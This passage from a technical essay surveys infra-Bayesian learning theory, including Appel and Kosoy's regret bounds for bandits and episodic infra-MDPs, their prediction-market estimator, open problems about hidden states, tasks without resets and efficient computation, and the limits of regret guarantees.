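where M̂(o) is the probability the market gave to o, μ is the distribution in the bettor's credal set that lies closest to the odds, and D is the distance between the two. The pessimist's wealth grows if the reward is below the market's expectation and shrinks if it is above. For every action, the algorithm sets the odds by minimizing a weighted sum of two things: the squared distances to the bettors' credal sets and the predicted reward. The weights depend on the bettors' wealth. At the minimum, the bets balance exactly, so total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome.

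This conservation of wealth forces the market to be accurate. Suppose the odds put an action's chance of success at 0.5, while a true hypothesis says it is between 0.6 and 0.9. The bettor for that hypothesis multiplies its wealth by about 1.10 after a success and 0.90 after a failure. If the true chance is 0.6, its wealth grows by about 1.5% per bet in the long run. A bettor that started with one two-thousandth of the total wealth would hold all of it after about 500 bets, so the odds cannot stay wrong for that long. Lasting over-optimism is ruled out in the same way, because it would make the pessimist too rich.

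For N hypotheses this gives

β ≤ ln(2N/δ) and α ≤ √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

With 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5 and ε about 0.0038. If DEC(ε) = ε, roughly as in the example of the safe and risky actions, the regret bound has three parts:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| 2T × DEC(ε) | about 7,600 |
| α | about 5,400 |
| 2Tδ | 2,000 |
| Total | about 15,000 |

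That is 0.015 per round. With a million hypotheses and the same DEC, the total would rise only to about 16,600, because β grows with the logarithm of N.

An infinite class can have the same kind of estimator if a finite number of hypotheses approximate all the others closely enough. Appel and Kosoy enlarge the credal sets of each hypothesis in this finite collection until they contain those of its neighbours, so the enlarged hypothesis is true whenever a neighbour is. This step isn't possible with hypotheses that specify exact probabilities, because such a hypothesis is false if it is only close to the truth.

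Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a precursor to this market, Garrabrant induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It also uses market prices as probabilities, and sets them so that no trader from a broad class of computable strategies can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant induction guarantees good behaviour in the long run, but a regret bound also needs a limit on the total error after T rounds, which the market of Appel and Kosoy provides.

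### A better bound for linear bandits

For the linear hypotheses of Kosoy's thesis, Appel and Kosoy prove that DEC(ε) is at most

16 (1/sine + 1) R √(WZ) × ε ln(1/ε)

for small ε. The class has Z dimensions, so β is of order Z log T and ε of order √(Z/T), up to logarithms. Multiplying by T gives regret of order

Z (1/sine + 1) R √(WT).

The earlier bound had Z² where the new one has Z, so for 100 dimensions the new bound is smaller by a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Its dependence on Z matches the known lower bound. The new proof assumes finitely many actions and outcomes, but the bound does not grow with their number.

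### The bound for episodic infra-MDPs

For infra-MDPs Appel and Kosoy replace the distance between whole trajectories with a sum of distances at the individual steps, averaged over the states that the estimate predicts the agent will visit. With this change, the fuzzy DEC is at most

2√(2(HSA + 1)) × ε,

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The bound on the DEC therefore grows with HSA and not with the number of policies.

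Estimation is harder, because credal sets can have any convex shape and no finite list of numbers describes them all. Appel and Kosoy avoid the difficulty by giving every infra-MDP a simpler surrogate, in three steps:

1. Find a deterministic policy that achieves the maximin value of the original, and compute the reward it guarantees from each step and state onwards.
2. For the action this policy recommends, keep only one constraint: the expected immediate reward plus the guaranteed value of the next state must be at least the guaranteed value of the current state.
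3. Leave all other actions completely unconstrained.

In the earlier two-step example, the guaranteed value at the start is 1.16, and the recommended action is "careful". Reaching Good is worth 1.6 and reaching Bad is worth 0.5, so the surrogate requires a success probability q with 1.6q + 0.5(1 − q) ≥ 1.16, which means q ≥ 0.6. The surrogate drops the original's upper limit of 0.9 and everything the original specified about "bold".

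The surrogate has the same maximin value as the original, and its looser constraints hold whenever the original's do. An agent with low regret on all surrogates therefore has low regret on all the original infra-MDPs. The agent does not need to know which surrogate belongs to the true infra-MDP, because its market contains bettors for an approximation of every possible constraint.

This market also needs a new kind of bettor. The distance is an average over the states that the estimate predicts, but the data come only from states the agent reaches, so an estimate could predict frequent visits to a state that the agent rarely reaches, and its errors there would go uncorrected. The new bettors profit when the market overstates how often the agent will reach a state where the market's predictions conflict with a hypothesis.

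A surrogate needs about S numbers for each step and state, or HS² in all, so β is of order HS², up to logarithms. Combining this with the bound on the DEC gives

T × √(HSA) × √(HS²/T) = H √(S³AT).

This holds for every infra-MDP of the given size, provided rewards are scaled so that at least one behavior of nature keeps the expected future reward at 1 or less, whatever the agent does and wherever it is in the episode. The rewards in the two-step example would have to be halved to meet this condition.

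Tian and colleagues allowed a total reward of up to H in an episode. Dividing their bound by H puts it on the same scale, where it becomes H(SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3). If we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A. For 10 states and 4 actions that means 40 million episodes, whatever their length. With 5 steps per episode, the two bounds on regret per episode compare as follows:

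| Episodes | Tian and colleagues | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 40 million | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 0.017 | 0.010 |

The crossover depends heavily on the number of states. With two states and two actions, it comes after 256 episodes, but with 100 states and four actions, it comes only after 4 × 10¹⁴ episodes. The improvement from T^(2/3) to √T is therefore mainly of theoretical interest for all but very small tasks. Unlike the new algorithm, the older one is also computationally efficient.

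### Which classes are learnable

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. If many hypotheses permit nature to produce nearly the same observations, the agent can't tell which of them is true, and no policy does well against all of them. A large DEC therefore forces some regret on every algorithm. If we leave out the cost of estimation, the upper and lower bounds compare as follows:

| DEC(ε) shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
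|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | theorem does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The known lower bound is much tighter for exact probabilities. For credal sets, the best exponent is still unknown in cases such as those in the second and third rows.

The two bounds are nevertheless close enough to give what Appel and Kosoy call a characterization of "power-law learnability", which means that some algorithm has regret of order T^p, with p < 1, on every hypothesis in the class. E2D achieves this if the DEC shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and there is an estimator whose α and β are at most of order T^q for some q < 1. No algorithm can achieve it if the DEC shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

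The market meets the estimation condition for finite classes and for infinite classes that a moderate number of hypotheses can approximate. For a larger class, a small DEC alone does not establish that an agent can learn, which is why the surrogates were necessary. Regret of order T/log T also fails the criterion, even though the average shortfall still goes to zero.

A related result shows how much the maximin benchmark matters. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) proves that the original DEC also determines whether low regret is possible in adversarial problems, but only after one adds all mixtures of the hypotheses to the class. In episodic tasks these mixtures include the combination locks with coin tosses, which do no harm under the maximin benchmark.

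### How far this answers Directions 3.1 and 3.2

For episodic tasks with visible states, the theorem gives most of what Kosoy asks for in Direction 3.1. One argument now yields √T regret bounds for both bandits and infra-MDPs. The theorem of Tian and colleagues is still useful below the crossover, where its bound is smaller. Kosoy had also hoped for a bound that depends on some measure of dimension, but the new bound for infra-MDPs still grows with the numbers of states and actions. The general theorem could give a dimension-based bound for a more structured class, but someone would first have to bound that class's DEC and find an estimator for it. Appel and Kosoy do this only for linear bandits.

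Direction 3.2 asks for an analogue of the eluder dimension. The fuzzy DEC serves much the same purpose and also comes with a lower bound. But calculating it means solving an optimization problem over all estimates, action distributions and weightings of hypotheses, which can be hard for a new class. The eluder dimension is defined more directly, in terms of sequences of surprising choices.

The proof for linear bandits does use a quantity more like the eluder dimension, the disagreement coefficient. Roughly, it measures how often hypotheses that fit the estimate well on average can conflict with it sharply on a particular choice. Appel and Kosoy show that this coefficient is at most Z for linear bandits, but they do not prove a general regret bound in terms of it. Direction 3.2 therefore has an answer in substance, but not yet in the form Kosoy requested.

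## Tasks without resets, hidden states and efficient computation: the position in December 2026

The 2025 bound for infra-MDPs covers only episodic tasks with visible states, and the algorithm that achieves it is not computationally efficient. Full reinforcement learning also includes agents that act without resets and see only part of the state.

### Tasks that never restart

Appel and Kosoy can treat an episode as one choice because a policy has the same credal set in every round. Without restarts, what a policy guarantees over the next H steps depends on the state in which the previous H steps ended, which nature partly controls. Treating the agent's whole life as a single episode gives no useful bound, because with only one round (T = 1), H√(S³AT) is larger than the most the agent could lose.

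For ordinary MDPs, theorists often assume a finite diameter instead, which is the expected number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. In an infra-MDP nature can obstruct the journey, so the definition needs another maximum:

D = max over states s, s′ of min over policies of max over nature's choices of E[steps from s to s′].

Suppose an agent in the state Bad moves to Good on each step with a probability anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5. Nature can then make reaching Good take 100 steps on average. If the interval starts at 0, nature can keep the agent in Bad forever and D is infinite, even though every fixed positive probability in the interval gives an ordinary MDP with a finite diameter.

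A finite D would be enough for some guarantee if the agent already knew how to get back. It could then make its own episodes by acting for H steps and returning to the start. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Each episode costs at most about D for the return, and about D more because the start may be an unfavourable state. Over N steps these costs are of order DN/H, while the 2025 bound contributes H^(3/2) √(S³AN). The best choice of H gives regret of order

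D^(3/5) (S³A)^(1/5) N^(4/5),

up to logarithms. This rough calculation leaves out the hard part, which is learning the way back. An agent that is still learning may follow a route that works only on a false hypothesis, and nature can leave that route open for a while before blocking it.

The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* credits Kosoy with a theorem that any class of finite, communicating infra-POMDPs is learnable. "Communicating" means that for any two states, the agent has a policy that gets from one to the other with probability 1, whatever nature does. "Learnable" means that as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its average regret goes to zero under every hypothesis in the class. The essay contains neither a proof nor a rate. No single rate could hold for all such classes, because they can include hypotheses with arbitrarily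 large diameters.

The condition is also stricter than necessary. A hypothesis that places no constraint on transitions is not communicating, because nature can keep the agent in any state. But if rewards depend only on the state, the maximin value of that hypothesis is the lowest possible reward, so no agent can have regret against it. A better condition would probably concern only the states that the agent needs in order to earn the maximin value.

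### Hidden states

The framework of Appel and Kosoy can express episodic infra-POMDPs. A policy chooses actions based on past observations, and the outcome of an episode is the sequence of observations. However, no regret bound for them can grow only polynomially with the number of states, as the bound for infra-MDPs does.

Kosoy's password lock shows why. If the agent can see the state, a lock with a password of n binary digits needs about 2ⁿ states, because the state records everything the agent has typed. Hiding the state reduces this to about 2n, because the state then only has to record how many digits the agent has entered and whether all of them are right. Suppose each episode is one attempt, with a reward of 1 for opening the lock. Each hypothesis fixes a password, so its maximin value is 1, but a failed attempt rules out only one password. If the password is a random string of 20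 binary digits, the agent fails about 524,000 times on average before its first success, even though the problem has only two actions and about 40 states. Every credal set here contains a single distribution, so the lock is an ordinary POMDP, and infra-POMDPs inherit the difficulty.

The difficulty shows up in the fuzzy DEC. If the agent's estimate predicts that every attempt will fail, and the weights are spread evenly over the 2²⁰ hypotheses, then only one hypothesis differs from the estimate for any password the agent tries, so the average squared distance is 2⁻²⁰. DEC(ε) therefore equals 1 until ε² falls below 2⁻²⁰. Although β is only about 21 for this class at δ = 0.001, the regret bound is uninformative until the agent has played more than 22 million episodes.

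A useful bound needs a further assumption, and one candidate is that observations reveal something about the hidden state. For example, a light might come on after each digit with probability 0.6 if all the digits so far are right, and 0.4 otherwise. The agent could then work out the digits one at a time. About 350 attempts identify each digit with 99.9% reliability, so 7,000 are enough for all 20.

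With credal sets, the light must remain informative whatever nature does. Suppose the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7 when the digits are right and between 0.3 and 0.5 when they are not. Nature can then choose 0.5 in both cases, which makes the light useless even though the maximin value is still 1. The assumption must therefore separate the observation probabilities that nature can choose in different hidden states.

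A lock that starts again after each attempt is communicating, so the learnability theorem applies to it. The theorem still applies if the password has 100 binary digits, which would take the agent around 10³⁰ attempts to find.

### Efficient computation

Direction 3.3 concerns the computation needed to learn in bandits. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, by Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak, gives a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T for one case. In this case, the arms x and the outcomes each fill a Euclidean ball, and a hypothesis consists of linear equations relating x to the mean outcome y. As in Kosoy's thesis, the regret also depends on how close the set of solutions to these equations comes to being tangent to the outcome ball.

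For a true hypothesis, the vectors (1, x, y) that satisfy the equations all lie in one linear subspace. The agent records which directions of this subspace it has observed by means of an ellipsoid, and repeats the following:

1. It gives each arm x a score, the minimum over all outcomes y of the reward plus λp. Here p measures how far (1, x, y) extends relative to the ellipsoid, so it is large in directions the agent has not yet observed.
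2. It plays the arm with the highest score and keeps the average outcome.
3. After n pulls, if n times the value of p for that average has reached 1, it stretches the ellipsoid towards the new vector and chooses an arm again.

The term λp makes the scores optimistic about outcomes the agent knows little about. Stretching happens only about log T times and adds a loss of order λ each time. An error of order 1/λ per round brings the total to about λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ = √T makes this of order √T, up to logarithms. An earlier version checked the average only at the end of blocks of fixed length and had regret of order T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the improvement.

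Choosing the arm means maximizing a minimum, which is often hard. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, leaving one maximization problem with a small, fixed number of quadratic constraints. Daniel Bienstock had already found a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems.

Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard (no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP). One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of the triangle in the earlier example and the natural shape when there are finitely many outcomes. Another is to let the set of arms be a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planning method does not guarantee a fast learning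 algorithm.

Planning is comparatively easy in infra-MDPs because nature chooses separately for each state and action. Robust MDP theorists call this property rectangularity, and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains how it makes it possible to compute optimal policies efficiently when the model is known. Learning the model efficiently, or doing without one, remains an unsolved problem.

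Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is far from practical. With 10 states and 5 steps, specifying a surrogate takes about 500 numbers. If each could take just ten values, a literal version of the prediction market would have 10⁵⁰⁰ bettors. Tian and colleagues' algorithm is efficient, but its regret grows as T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy point to an earlier polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games with √T regret, but it requires the agent to see the opponent's actions. They consider this unnatural for their purposes, since an agent sees what happens but not which distribution nature picked. The earlier algorithm's regret also grows with the number of opponent actions, which can be enormous when the opponent represents nature.

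They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T times a polynomial in H, S and A when the agent can't see nature's choices. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak still listed efficient learning in Appel and Kosoy's setting as future work.

### Beliefs that credal sets cannot express

Direction 3.4 concerns bandits with more general beliefs. Such a belief can be a set of pairs rather than a set of distributions. Each pair consists of a distribution μ scaled by a factor λ, and a constant b. Under a pair, a reward f has the value λE_μ[f] + b, and the agent plans for the pair with the lowest value.

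An agent needs the constant when it updates on evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability q between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent sees heads. Let f be what it can still earn and t what its policy would have earned after tails. Before the toss, the policy was worth qf + (1 − q)t, and the infra-Bayesian update keeps the second term as a constant. If t is 0, the worst case is q = 0.3, with a value of 0.3f. If t is 1 and f is less than 1, the worst case is q = 0.7, with a value of 0.7f + 0.3. The distribution the agent should guard against therefore depends on what its policy would have earned after tails, even though the coin landed heads. An agent that ignored this might abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Appel and Kosoy define hypotheses by credal sets alone, so their theorem does not settle Direction 3.4.

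*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists the representation of Newcomb-like environments among the framework's achievements. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds 1 dollar, and an opaque box holds 10 dollars if a predictor expects the agent to leave the transparent box alone. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor reads p. If the predictor has accuracy α, the agent's expected reward works out as

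11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

Taking one box is therefore best when α is above 0.55. At α = 0.9 it earns 9 dollars on average, and taking both boxes earns 2. The agent chose correctly throughout, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

If the accuracy were unknown, the general theorem of 2025 could apply to repeated rounds of this game by treating each p as an arm, since the theorem allows an arm's credal set to depend on the arm in any way. This approach would not cover a predictor that examines the whole learning algorithm rather than just the policy for one round. The infra-MDP bound is harder to extend to this game, because in an infra-MDP the credal set depends on the state and the action taken, not on what the agent would have done elsewhere.

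### An implemented agent

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof of concept for an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems without states. In their main learning experiment, two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse case, whereas the Bayesian agents start with a specific probability. "Greedy" agents always choose the arm with the highest estimated value.

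| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the regret caused by a badly wrong prior but does no better than a Bayesian agent with the right one. In safe worlds, its caution leads to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls.

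These figures have little bearing on Kosoy's problem, even apart from the missing states. Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy given knowledge of the true world, not against a maximin value. If the only hypothesis leaves open whether the better arm is dangerous, an agent that always avoids that arm has no infra-Bayesian regret. If the class also contains the hypothesis that the world is safe, the same agent falls short by 0.4 in every round of a safe world, and an agent would have to explore to satisfy a regret bound. Aryal and colleagues say that their regret bounds "remain linear", and a solution to Kosoy's problem has to beat that rate.

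### What a regret bound leaves open

Low infra-Bayesian regret may also not ensure sensible behavior. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, written before Kosoy's bandit analysis was published, concludes that the provable guarantees are "pretty weak", though its author thinks the theory may be a step in the right direction.

The essay's simplest example has two actions and two observations. Action X has a loss of 0 and action Y a loss of 1, while observation 0 has a loss of 0 and observation 1 a loss of 10. In the actual environment, actions have no effect on observations, so playing Y only adds to the loss. Suppose a policy plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X after the first deviation. If the observations alternate forever, the policy never stops playing Y, yet its regret is low on every one-step hypothesis.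 Nature can maintain the alternation only if it has almost complete control over the observations, and with that much control it would do more harm by always producing a 1. The agent would then lose 10 per step, whereas under alternation it loses 5 on average from the observations plus 1 for playing Y.

A class of hypotheses with states can include the alternating pattern, and including it rules out this policy. But a similar policy could fail on another regular sequence, such as one with a 1 at every square-free position (a number not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a complete description of this sequence. Suppose one hypothesis requires a 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and leaves the other positions open. Nature can then produce a 1 at two thirds of positions, at an average cost of 6.67. Against a policy that plays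 Y whenever it sees the square-free pattern, nature does better by producing that pattern, which raises the average cost to 7.08 (6.08 plus 1). The policy has regret of about 0.41 per step, so a regret bound excludes it.

The protection depends on a hypothesis that accounts for most of what goes well. One that mentioned only multiples of 4 would not be enough, because nature could then impose a loss of 7.5 without any trick.

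The essay illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. When the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, events are going better than any of its hypotheses requires, so the regret bound no longer gives it a reason to avoid the stove. Choosing the policy that is best on average under a prior does not always help either. With a contrived prior, an agent could keep playing Y because Morse-code messages promise a reward for it, even though every earlier promise was false.

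A commenter replied that touching the stove is exploration, much as early chemists' experiments may have looked foolish. A natural algorithm such as UCB would touch it only if doing so were best under some plausible hypothesis. The essay's author answered that this agent had already seen the stove burn many times, and that the weather should make no difference. The commenter accepted that a regret bound does not rule out this behavior and proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that is still optimal when the true hypothesis includes a little noise. The commenter then withdrew this, because several hypotheses can be true at once and there may be no policy that is optimal for all of them. The commenter suggested that with a rich enough class, there may always be some way touching the stove could help, so the agent has to keep trying.

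The 2025 theorem does not resolve the objection. In the alternating environment, a true one-step hypothesis must allow nature to make either observation certain, so by convexity it must also allow every probability in between. Under this hypothesis, the only true one, the best guaranteed loss is 10 per step. The wasteful policy loses 6 per step, so it beats the benchmark by 4 while playing the worse action forever, and no improvement in the regret rate would rule it out. One might still prove that a particular algorithm, such as E2D, avoids this behavior, but that would require a different theorem.

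The essay also discusses hypotheses under which events outside the agent's model cause an average loss of at most c. Its author doubts that this works, because the hypothesis has to specify a period over which to average. Episodes provide such a period, and Appel and Kosoy's surrogates have a similar form, since they set only a lower limit on expected reward. But a hypothesis of this kind is false if the expected loss in any one episode exceeds c, even if the average over many episodes is much lower.

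### The current priorities of Kosoy's group

In the undated funding application *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy names three main areas of work at her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. One is compositional learning theory, which studies how algorithms can learn from exponentially less data by exploiting the way the world is built from parts. It could help with how present bounds depend on the number of states. Another is metacognitive agents, which would reason about computations and deal with traps. The third is multi-agent theory, the only area where the application mentions infra-Bayesianism by name. The group wants to use infra-Bayesianism there to avoid the grain-of-truth problem.
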